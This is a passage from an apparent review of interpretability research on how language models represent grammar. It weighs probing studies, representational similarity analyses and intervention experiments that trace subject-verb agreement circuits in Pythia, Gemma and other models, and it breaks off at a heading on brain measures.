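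The probes did much better than raw activations overall, and word predictability hardly affected them, so they were detecting something related to structure. But they were biased towards links between neighbouring words, perhaps because most links in their training sentences are short. When a probe wrongly attaches "moves" to "cat", we can't tell whether the error is in the model's own processing or only in the probe.

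### Probe scores and grammar scores in 32 models

If probes detect the syntax that models use to judge sentences, models with higher probe scores should also do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English sentences, and chose the layer where the probe worked best. They then compared that probe's score on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP with the model's accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

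Besides the structural probe, they trained two other syntactic probes: an orthogonal version, which can only rotate the activations and stretch or shrink them along each axis, and a head-word probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on.

Probe scores and grammar scores could correlate just because better models have activations that are more informative in every way. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe to predict how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. GloVe distances mostly reflect meaning. The control probe compared only words of the same part of speech, so that it couldn't succeed by separating nouns from verbs.

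For each probe, they fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

| Probe | Slope (β₁) | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.0 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

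A slope of 0.133 means that a probe score 10 points higher goes with a BLiMP score about 1.3 points higher. Adjusted R² estimates the share of the variation in BLiMP scores between models that the regression line explains, and it can fall slightly below zero when the line explains nothing. Structural probe scores explained about 5% of this variation. Only the control probe, which had learned about word meaning, gave a significant result.

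Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing "*does not* at all predict" performance on such tests, which is too strong. The figures for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope, so there could be no relationship, or one more than twice as steep as the estimate. The 32 models are also not independent, since they include four sizes of GPT-2 and five Llama models. Still, the results show that one can't infer a model's grammar score from its probe score with any confidence.

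Breaking BLiMP into its 13 grammatical phenomena didn't help much. For subject-verb agreement, where one might expect the closest link to syntax, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and far from significant. Two of the probes did predict accuracy on anaphor agreement (such as choosing between "themselves" and "herself"), even after correction for multiple tests. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms just as convincingly, so Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading much into an isolated correlation. That comparison is not quite fair to the syntactic probes, because irregular forms largely depend on knowledge of individual words.

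The researchers also looked at single links, such as the critical link between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". They counted a match when the structural probe found this link and the model preferred the grammatical sentence, or when both failed. On three of four difficult test sets, most models had match rates between 40% and 60%.

A match rate of around 50%, which looks like chance, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. Suppose a model gets 90% of pairs right and the probe finds the critical link in 50% of sentences. If the two outcomes were unrelated, they would match 50% of the time. If the model failed only on sentences where the probe also failed, the closest relationship these success rates allow, they would still match only 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa would have been more informative. A separate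 comparison of whole trees supports the paper's conclusion better. Only eight of the 67 BLiMP sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right than on those they got wrong.

Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the literature. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between phenomena. But models' accuracy on grammar tests varies considerably between phenomena.

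So probe scores don't always track grammaticality judgements across models. But two models with equal BLiMP scores and different probe scores may still process syntax alike. The probe detects only what a linear projection can extract from one layer, so it may miss information that one of the models stores elsewhere or in another form. It also assumes a particular kind of tree. In "the keys have rusted", the trees that Agarwal and colleagues used link "keys" to "rusted", although the verb that agrees with "keys" is "have". They had to exclude such sentences from the test of critical links. A model that linked "keys" directly to "have" would be well suited to handling agreement but would lose points on the probe.

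Equal probe scores wouldn't establish that two models process syntax alike. A probe could extract a syntax tree from both models even if only one of them uses it, and only an intervention on the activations could reveal that difference.

### A direction for grammaticality

A model may not need a whole parse tree to tell good sentences from bad ones. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for something simpler, a single direction in the activations that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Their mass-mean probe averages the vectors of known grammatical sentences to get μ₁ and those of ungrammatical sentences to get μ₀, then subtracts:

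θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The researchers first subtract the overall average from every vector. To classify a new sentence with vector x, the probe multiplies the matching entries of θ and x, adds the results, and labels the sentence grammatical if the total is above zero. The probe is so simple that it has little capacity to learn the task by itself, which makes a positive result more credible.

Li and Kim tested 25 models from five families, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They took each sentence's vector from the last layer, at the final punctuation mark. They calculated θ from example sentences in linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets in BLiMP. They counted the probe as successful on a set if it reliably beat versions trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points, which is a fairly low bar. The probe succeeded on nine sets in the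 smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 63 in the largest, Qwen3-14B. In five of the strongest models, successful probes averaged only 66.6% on English sentences.

The probes don't seem to be merely detecting improbable sentences. Li and Kim calculated θ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should have made a probe that relied on probability fail, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. In another experiment, the probes failed at the word before an error and began to succeed at the error itself.

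The probe failed to detect some grammatical contrasts across models. Li and Kim don't name these contrasts in their discussion, and they leave open whether the models lack an internal distinction or have one that this probe can't find. A comparison with probabilities gives some reason to think the probe is at fault. When they compared the probe's scores for the two sentences in each pair, the probe did better than probabilities on some BLiMP sets in nearly every model, while probabilities did better on others. If a model reliably gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, it must distinguish the two sentences somewhere, even if the probe finds no difference at the final punctuation mark.

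Finding a direction for grammaticality in the activations of two models wouldn't show that they compute their judgments in the same way. The first-noun model and the head-rule model both prefer "is" after "the key to the cabinets", so both could have a direction that separates right from wrong verbs in sentences of that kind. The direction would reflect the result of applying a rule, and the two models could have applied different rules.

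Li and Kim found one difference between capable models. In the Llama models they tested, a direction calculated from English sentences worked almost as often on other languages, including Russian and Chinese, as a direction calculated from the language itself. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, which were also among the five models with the strongest English results, the English direction's success rate fell sharply on other languages. Some models therefore seem to represent grammaticality in a more general way than others. But Li and Kim didn't match the models on their judgements in those other languages, so the result doesn't show that models with the same judgements process syntax differently.

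### Comparing whole patterns of activation

A probe can find only the property its designers trained it to find. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. They run the same sentences through two models and, within each model, calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of sentences. They then correlate the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that sentences with similar activations in one model tend to have similar activations in the other. Because RSA compares distances, the two models don't need to have the same number of neurons.

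Suppose one set of activations separates sentences by grammaticality and another separates them by the number of the subject. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the distance be 0 within a group and 1 between groups:

| Pair of sentences | By grammaticality | By subject number |
|---|---|---|
| The keys rust / The keys rusts | 1 | 0 |
| The keys rust / The key rusts | 0 | 1 |
| The keys rust / The key rust | 1 | 1 |
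| The keys rusts / The key rusts | 1 | 1 |
| The keys rusts / The key rust | 0 | 1 |
| The key rusts / The key rust | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.5. Two layers of the same model could produce this correlation if the earlier layer stores the subject's number and the later one has already computed whether the verb agrees with it. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that the activations come from models that handle agreement differently. An RSA score can depend heavily on which layers and word positions researchers compare.

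### Models trained by prediction, by feedback or by both

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to small models trained on Brocanto2, the artificial language that Morgan-Short and her collaborators taught in two ways. All the models had the same two-layer Transformer design with about 15 million parameters. The prediction model learned to predict the next word of grammatical sentences. The feedback model learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical from labeled examples of both. A combined model learned both tasks.

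| Models compared | Correlation in layer 1 | Correlation in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and feedback | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Prediction and combined | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Feedback and combined | 0.357 | 0.543 |
| Prediction models with different seeds | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Feedback models with different seeds | 0.762 | 0.775 |

The prediction and feedback models had almost nothing in common by this measure, although models trained the same way from different seeds were quite similar. Similarly, people who learned Brocanto2 by different methods showed different brain responses. But those people had taken the same judgement test, while the two models were tested on different tasks. The prediction model scored 91%, the share of its generated sentences that were both new and grammatical. The feedback model scored 100%, its accuracy in judging sentences it had not seen in training. A model can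 write grammatical sentences without being able to recognise every kind of error, so these scores can't show that the two models behave alike.

The researchers didn't compare the two models on minimal pairs, though they could have done so easily. They had corrected versions of the ungrammatical sentences, which would have made the pairs, and they calculated the prediction model's probabilities for another analysis.

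The feedback and combined models are a better pair to compare because both were given the judgement test, scoring 100% and 97%. The test used a fifth of the 288 sentences, or about 58, so the scores differ by roughly two sentences. The two models' activations correlated at 0.36 in the first layer and 0.54 in the second, well below the correlations between feedback models that differed only in seed. This is fairly good evidence that models can score similarly on a grammaticality test but have different activations. The scores are still only loosely matched, partly because the researchers used the same test sentences to help choose each model's best checkpoint.

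The difference in activations may also have little to do with grammar. Yang and colleagues compared vectors at the last word of each sentence, where the feedback model only has to classify the sentence, while the combined model also has to predict what comes next. The two could check grammar in the same way and differ only in the other information they keep. The prediction model was also at a disadvantage because its training included no ungrammatical sentences, which made up half of the sentences in the comparison. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training material, as well as in the task, could explain their results.

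The researchers also compared models that took the same judgement test. A reward model guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and received a reward for a correct guess, without being given the right answer. Across ten seeds, its best accuracy averaged 96%. The researchers compared it with the feedback model using brain scans of 102 people learning Brocanto2. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. RSA can compare a model with a brain just as it compares two models, by checking whether sentences that produce similar activations in the model also produce similar patterns in the scan.

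The feedback model's activations aligned significantly with brain activity for four of ten seeds, and the reward model's for none. These counts alone don't establish a difference between the models (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09). When the researchers averaged over seeds, the feedback model aligned significantly in one of two layers and the reward model in neither, but that isn't a direct test of the difference either. The prediction model aligned with brain activity for all ten seeds, even though participants were judging sentences and receiving feedback in the scanner.

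### Similar activations and similar computation

The main objection to these comparisons is that the similarity between two models' activations can overstate or understate the similarity between their computations. In an extreme example, Braun and colleagues gave a network elephant-shaped activations without changing its answers.

RSA can also score two models as similar when they differ in an important way. Suppose one model represents the subject's number as +1 or −1 on one axis and the length of the sentence as +3 or −3 on another. A second model represents length in the same way but doesn't represent number at all. Across four sentences, one for each combination of number and length, a difference in number adds 4 to the squared distance in the first model, while a difference in length adds 36 in both. The two models' squared distances correlate at 0.995, even though the second model's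 activations contain nothing that could make a verb agree with its subject. Large features dominate the measure, whether or not they matter for grammar. Two models that represent number identically could therefore get a low score because they differ in some larger feature.

The best reply is that researchers didn't engineer the activations of ordinary trained models, and that training seems to constrain those activations. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models trained with different seeds still had similar activations. Comparisons between seeds can therefore serve as a baseline. If two models differ much more than two runs of the same model do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. The altered copies in Sun and Toneva's congruity test serve a similar purpose.

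This reply seems right for differences in representation. It is less convincing for differences in algorithm, because a difference can be reproducible and still be irrelevant to grammar. The combined model has to predict the next word whatever its seed, so it will probably always keep some information that the feedback model can discard. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing activations at the verb in sentences of equal length that vary only in whether the subject and verb are singular or plural. If the two models still differed more than runs of the same model with different seeds, they would probably be representing agreement differently. Even then, the models might not use those parts of their activations to choose the verb.

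## Interventions that show which components carry agreement

Researchers test whether a model uses part of its activations to choose a verb by changing that part while the model is running and checking whether the choice changes. Subject-verb agreement suits this method because the two sentences in a test can differ in a single word. Such interventions have shown that the components a model uses for agreement can change during training while the model still gets most test sentences right. Researchers disagree about when different components count as different mechanisms.

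### Ablation and interchange on two sentences

In a simple example, the base input is "the key to the cabinet" and the donor input is "the keys to the cabinet". A good model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after the base, and the reverse after the donor. We might suspect that one attention head carries the subject's number to the last word, "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb.

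Ablation tests whether the model needs the head:

1. Run the model on many sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, and average the head's output at the last word. The average gives no clue to the number of any particular subject.
2. Run the model on the base sentence, but replace the head's output with this average. Let the later layers work as usual.
3. Check how far the model's preference for "is" has shrunk.

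An interchange intervention tests whether the head's output can change the verb:

1. Run the model on the donor and save the head's output at the last word.
2. Run the model on the base, but replace the head's output with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model now prefers "are", even though the sentence still contains "key".

Yao and colleagues measure the preference with the agreement gap, which for this pair is

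G = log [ P(is) / P(are) ]

averaged over all the pairs in the test. If "is" has a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.01, the gap is log 30, or 3.4. A gap of zero means no preference, and a negative gap means that the model prefers the donor's verb. From the gaps they calculate two scores:

Necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

Sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_donor)

For the circuit they eventually found in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, the average gaps were as follows:

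| Run | Gap | Verb preference |
|---|---|---|
| Base | +3.48 | Base's verb about 32 times as probable |
| Base with the circuit ablated | +0.76 | Base's verb about twice as probable |
| Base with the circuit swapped | −2.29 | Donor's verb about 10 times as probable |
| Donor | −3.48 | Donor's verb about 32 times as probable |

Necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

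A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping the component has the same effect as swapping the subject while the rest of the network runs normally, not that the component could handle agreement alone. A component that matters can also have low necessity. If two heads carried the same signal and either was enough, ablating one would change little, so each would score near zero.

Ablation can also cause damage largely unrelated to the property under study. When Yao and colleagues ablated every first-layer neuron at the subject, the probability of the right verb fell by more than half. They describe the damage as global and left that layer out of their circuit, though they suspect that the layer first constructs the number signal. An interchange between "key" and "keys" is more specific because it changes only what differs between the two sentences.

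### Agreement moves to another head during training

Yao and colleagues studied one run of Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of 8 heads, and ten seeds of Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The developers of these open models published checkpoints from throughout the 143,000 steps of training. The test sentences followed the pattern "The guard near the doctors". The researchers used 400 pairs to find components and another 192 to test them.

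The models learned agreement in the first 2% of training. The ten seeds' median accuracy was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers intervened on every head at the last word and ranked each by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores. In Pythia-1b, three heads mattered most. "L15 H7" means head 7 in layer 15, counting from zero.

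| Training step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

A head keeps its label throughout a training run, so these figures describe a real change in which component carried agreement. The main route for the subject's number also gained a step, which renumbering the heads could not explain. In a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet", L15 H7 drew the number almost entirely from "keys". By the end of training, L13 H7 also drew it from the preposition "to", and that path had about half the effect of the direct one. The preposition is the same in both sentences of a pair, so an earlier component must have passed the number on to it.

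The neurons changed less abruptly. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject by their estimated contribution to agreement, then looked for the smallest top-ranked set with at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, this set shrank from about 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and had 31 at the end. These sizes are estimates because the researchers tested sets whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were also in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 of them remained in the final set.

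Meanwhile, the neurons' effects had begun to pass through a different head. To measure this, the researchers swapped a neuron's activation and recorded the effect on the verb, then repeated the swap while holding one head's signal from that neuron's position at its base value. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. The important neurons mostly worked through L15 H7 early in training and through L13 H7 by the end. The late circuit therefore seems to reuse many of the early circuit's neurons but connect them to the verb through a different head.

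Pythia-1b's accuracy fell by about four percentage points between the two checkpoints, or eight more failures on 192 pairs. All the later checkpoint's errors were in sentences where the other noun differed in number from the subject, like "the key to the cabinets". The new route might have made the model more vulnerable to such nouns, or it might be unrelated to the drop in accuracy, which Yao and colleagues call "somewhat mysterious". A stricter comparison would use only the pairs that both checkpoints get right, which would make it unlikely that the early model's main head lost its role because the model had stopped doing the task.

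### Eighteen neurons and one head

The researchers then built a small circuit for the final Pythia-1b from L13 H7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and detect plurals. One, for example, has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on other words. Singular seems to be the default, which fits the models' preference for singular verbs at the start of training.

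L13 H7 carries the signal to the last word, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb. Three of them make the right verb more likely and five make it less likely. Ablating those five increases the agreement gap by about 25%. Yao and colleagues do not explain why training would keep them.

One direction in the head's 256-dimensional output at the last word accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. Replacing only the value along that direction with its average gave a necessity of 71%, compared with 67% for the whole head. Ablating the rest of the output slightly increased the agreement gap.

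The circuit also works on sentences that the researchers did not use to find it:

| Sentence type | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences adapted from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

An adverb before the verb weakened the circuit's effect more, with sufficiency falling to 42% after "The guard near the doctors often". Swapping the circuit cut the agreement gap from 3.70 to 0.56 but did not reverse the average preference. The model still handled these sentences well. Yao and colleagues suspect that the last eight neurons work mainly when the verb comes directly after a noun. If so, the model must use other neurons after an adverb.

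Another variation tests the first-noun rule, which the basic sentences cannot exclude. In "At the office, the guards near the doctor", the first noun is singular but the subject is plural. A model following the first-noun rule would choose a singular verb for both "guard" and "guards". In Pythia-1b, changing only the number of the subject moved the average gap from 4.33 to −4.31, so the model was mostly taking number from the subject. However, the introductory phrases all contained singular nouns and ended before the subject, so these sentences do not exclude a rule such as "use the first noun after the introductory phrase".

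The circuit does not explain how the model identifies the subject. Neurons that detect plurals after "the" would presumably also respond to "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets", so something has to make L13 H7 draw on "key" instead. The head rule and its shallow alternatives differ in how they choose between these nouns. Yao and colleagues traced how number information travels from the subject to the verb, but two models could transmit it in the same way and still identify the subject by different rules.

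The researchers also built the circuit partly by hand, adding some neurons they had found by another method and then removing three of 21 candidates because the circuit worked nearly as well without them. They acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete, since L15 H2 and neurons at the preposition also carry number. They did not build an equally detailed circuit for the Pythia-410m runs, so the evidence across seeds covers only which heads matter and how many neurons are involved.

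### Differences between seeds

None of the ten Pythia-410m runs had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training, but in four of them the most important head stayed the same. The third head may contribute very little, so a change in the top three doesn't necessarily mean a complete reorganisation. In Pythia-1b, the third-ranked head scored only 7.2% at step 2,000 and 6.4% at the end.

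| Run | Subject neurons, step 2,000 | Subject neurons, end | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 766 | 12 | L22 H11 (69.9%) | L22 H11 (65.2%) |
| Seed 1 | 462 | 6 | L19 H15 (89.9%) | L19 H15 (80.7%) |
| Seed 2 | 345 | 48 | L23 H10 (49.4%) | L21 H9 (33.9%) |
| Seed 3 | 491 | 30 | L23 H11 (55.6%) | L23 H0 (52.5%) |
| Seed 4 | 446 | 255 | L17 H8 (93.7%) | L22 H6 (71.3%) |
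| Seed 5 | 477 | 29 | L20 H15 (80.4%) | L20 H15 (87.6%) |
| Seed 6 | 569 | 8 | L21 H6 (42.1%) | L22 H4 (56.2%) |
| Seed 7 | 473 | 14 | L17 H3 (68.6%) | L17 H3 (50.9%) |
| Seed 8 | 467 | 14 | L22 H7 (85.0%) | L16 H13 (48.6%) |
| Seed 9 | 472 | 58 | L23 H1 (58.6%) | L16 H14 (32.4%) |

Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so their labels can be compared across a row but not down a column. Layers are easier to compare because they have a fixed order. At the end, every leading head was in the last third of the network, and their average depth was close to that of L13 H7 in Pythia-1b.

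The percentages do not depend on how the heads are numbered. One head in seed 5 scored 87.6%, while the best head in seed 9 scored only 32.4%. The final number of neurons at the subject also ranged from 6 to 58, excluding seeds 3 and 4, which had sudden setbacks in training. The runs differ in how widely agreement is distributed across components. As with circuit sizes in GPT-2 seeds, the algorithm could still be the same despite this difference in components. The seeds also differed in test accuracy, which ranged from 88.5% to 100% at step 2,000.

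The setbacks showed unusually clearly that a model can keep or regain agreement while the neurons that handle it change. In seed 3, a sudden rise in prediction error around step 83,000 had no lasting effect on agreement, but it disrupted the neurons that handled it. Twelve neurons were important at step 50,000 and 30 at the end of training, with none in common. Seed 4 had a similar setback around step 123,000 and lost much of its ability to make verbs agree. It relearned agreement before training ended, but needed 255 neurons to reach the 50% threshold, compared with 35 at step 50,000.

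Both cases involve a single run, so they are not typical of training. But seed 3 shows that a network can change which neurons it uses for agreement and still get agreement right.

### A shared algorithm in other models and languages

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's algorithm can stay stable while its components change. The study traced circuits for four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues conclude that findings about small models can still be informative after further training and at larger scale. Applying this conclusion to the largest systems of 2026 is extrapolation, because they are far outside the range tested.

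A stable algorithm is less surprising when its description is broad. In a Transformer, only attention moves information from one word to another. If two sentences differ only in the subject, any Transformer that chooses the right verb for both must use attention to carry number from the subject to where it predicts the verb. So every Transformer that passes the test fits the description "detect the subject's number, carry it forward, choose a verb." Stability would be more informative if the description also covered how the model chooses between nouns, or whether it carries number in one step or several.

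Models need not concentrate number in one head and one direction, but this pattern also appears outside the Pythia family. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2B in English and Spanish. In both languages, the most important head for agreement wrote the subject's number along a single direction, and later neurons used it to favour singular or plural verbs. They also found heads with a similar role in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The main head in Gemma 2B has the same label as the one in Pythia-1b, L13H7, by coincidence.

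The researchers tested whether the two languages shared the signal by adding the direction they had found with English sentences to the head's output while Gemma 2B processed Spanish. The model switched from singular Spanish verbs to plural ones, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention also weakened the preference for the right Spanish verb, but it reversed the average preference only for plural subjects. The sharing was also incomplete in Gemma 2B, which for Spanish relied more on neurons in a later layer, including some specific to languages other than English.

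Pythia-1b and Gemma 2B seem to share part of an algorithm for agreement but represent number differently near the output. In both, a leading attention head passes on number along one direction in activation space. At the last word, Pythia-1b has one neuron that is active after plural subjects and favours "are", and another that is active after singular subjects and favours "is". In Gemma 2B, a single neuron largely handles both, favouring plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. Gemma's neurons can take large negative values because its layers have a different design. The two models were given different tests, so they are not a behaviourally matched pair.

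Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They prompted models for the present tense of a verb after a given pronoun, and kept only items the model answered correctly. They then swapped each head's output between prompts with different pronouns and recorded the effects. Within each model, they correlated these effects between languages to see whether the same heads mattered.

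Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar patterns, while Chinese and other languages whose verbs don't were less similar to them. English was in between, but closer to the languages with richer endings when the pronoun required the ending -s, as in "she speaks", than when it didn't, as in "I speak". Since both conditions use the same language and model, this is good evidence that the similarity depends on the grammatical operation.

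The amount of sharing depended on the measure, though. Similarity was higher when the researchers measured how much a head restored the contrast between two verb forms than when they measured only its effect on the correct form. The second measure also picks up influences on the verb unrelated to agreement.

Gidi and colleagues also report that important heads shared by two languages distributed their attention in nearly the same way, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they described each head with only three numbers, the shares of attention going to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and "everything else" usually receives most of the attention. Even languages with and without agreement, which were supposed to contrast, have average profiles with a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 would mean identical proportions). The prompts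 were also unlike ordinary sentences, so the heads might play different roles in normal text.

### Many circuits or one mechanism

Researchers often find circuits with an automatic search that removes connections from a network until removing more would change its answers too much. If two searches return different circuits, that does not necessarily mean the network uses different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing only the frequency of the words in the input.

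Their main task was copying, in which the model should predict "D" after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". They divided words into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. They ran the search three times for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits from different bands had different connections, which could give the impression that the models had one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones.

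The researchers then tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also worked across bands. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits, so the search itself produced many of the differences. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement had the same outcome.

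To check that their test could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall memorised answers after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their test detected the difference. The test could still miss finer differences, such as which neurons a component uses or which word positions it draws on.

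Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, reached a different conclusion by varying the structure of the task. For example, they gave models a list of boxes and objects, asked which object was in a particular box, and varied the position of the right answer in the list. They found a separate circuit for each variant, then tested each circuit on another variant while replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit. A circuit "transferred" if it reproduced the model's preference for the right answer on the other variant about as well as the circuit found for that variant did.

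| Task | Transferred both ways | Transferred one way | Transferred neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for examples of one task. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for this, but the 86 one-way transfers are ambiguous because one circuit may do everything the other does plus some extra steps. For example, a model might process a sentence with three names using the same mechanism it uses for two, plus a way of handling the third.

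A circuit can fail badly on a distant variant of a task even when circuits change gradually from one variant to the next. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object in a list scored 0.93 when the answer was that object but 0.27 when the answer was the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions transferred much better, and overlap between circuits fell steadily as the positions grew further apart, so it would be hard to say where one mechanism ended and another began.

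The two papers conflict only in part, since both found that circuits transferred between tasks that involve copying from an earlier sequence. Their results differ mainly where Rai and colleagues changed more than the frequency or form of the words. Finding different circuits is therefore not enough to establish different mechanisms, though a model may still handle two sets of examples differently when they share a task name.

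Yao and colleagues also found that their agreement circuit's activations transfer better in one direction than the other. When they inserted activations from sentences like "The guard near the doctors" into short sentences like "The guard", sufficiency was 85%. In the reverse direction, it was 59%. Together with the failure after adverbs, this suggests that Pythia-1b uses a shared mechanism for agreement in most of the tested sentences, but that some parts of the mechanism depend on the sentence.

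### Mechanisms shared between constructions

Linguists also group different constructions under one rule, but models don't necessarily group them the same way. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) examined two such groups, mainly in Pythia-1b.

The first group contains sentences with a gap, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked". The researchers swapped activations between these sentences and versions without a gap. The same few heads in the middle layers had the largest effects across seven constructions with gaps. The second group contains sentences with words like "any", which need a suitable context. "No student has liked any" can begin a good sentence, while "The student has liked any" is much odder. The important components varied across eight constructions of this kind, and the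 researchers found no shared mechanism.

When Kumon and Yanaka amplified three of the heads they had linked to gaps, the model also did better on BLiMP's agreement pairs. All the improvement came from sentences with another noun between subject and verb. The heads may therefore help the model follow sentence structure more generally, the part of agreement that Yao and colleagues' circuit leaves out. One of the three appears to be L7 H6, which Yao and colleagues rank third for agreement at the end of training. Both teams studied Pythia-1b, so their head labels can be compared if both number heads from zero.

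This evidence is too weak to conclude that gaps and agreement share a mechanism, since amplifying a head can improve performance for several reasons and L7 H6 scored only 6.4% for agreement. But a model may have one component that helps with several grammatical rules, and it may also use several mechanisms for what linguists treat as a single rule. A list of the components that handle "syntax" in two models could hide such differences.

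### How the method affects the answer

Different ways of searching the same network can give different results. Kumon and Yanaka compared direct swaps of activations with a method that trains a direction to control the model's answer. The trained directions often worked poorly on new words and sentence patterns, while the direct swaps gave consistent results. Training was more reliable within individual heads, where Yao and colleagues used it to find the single direction in L13 H7.

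Yao and colleagues compared their ranking of neurons with one that also counted each neuron's indirect effects. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings, so the small circuit does not depend much on the choice of ranking. But two studies of the same model that each listed a thousand relevant neurons could disagree about most of them if they used different rankings.

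How researchers test a circuit affects how accurate it appears. Some keep only the connections that the search selected. Others keep every outgoing connection from the selected components, which restores much more of the original network. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser test could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Because it restores so much of the network, it might make nearly any circuit seem to work on any input, which could hide a real difference.

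Prompts can also change a circuit's size. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025), the circuit needed 12 of the model's 144 attention heads for simple prompts and 125 for the most complex ones. These figures are more useful as an illustration of this effect than as a measurement of GPT-2's mechanism, because the model scored only about 63 to 70% on the simple prompts and the search could miss heads that work only in combination.

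Researchers comparing two equally accurate models should therefore use the same sentences and search method for both, and repeat the search within each model. If the circuits differ no more between models than between repeated searches of one model, researchers have little reason to infer different processing. A larger difference would still not show at what level the models differ. Researchers can test a circuit on other sentences within one model, but they cannot directly insert head L20 H15 from a model trained with one seed into a model trained with another, because the second model's later components use grammatical number in a different form. They have to describe what each component does and compare the descriptions, or use a method such as Sun and Toneva's congruity test.

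## Event-related and other brain measures applied to language models

Neuroscientists compare how different people's brains respond to the same sentences, and researchers have adapted this approach to language models. Some use a model's word probabilities to predict human ERPs or reading times. Others look for a signal inside a network that behaves like an N400 or a P600, or repeat a brain-imaging experiment with models in place of people. Some of these measures could in principle show that two models with equal grammar scores process errors differently. But most of the studies address other questions and don't use models matched on grammar scores.

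### Surprisal and the N400

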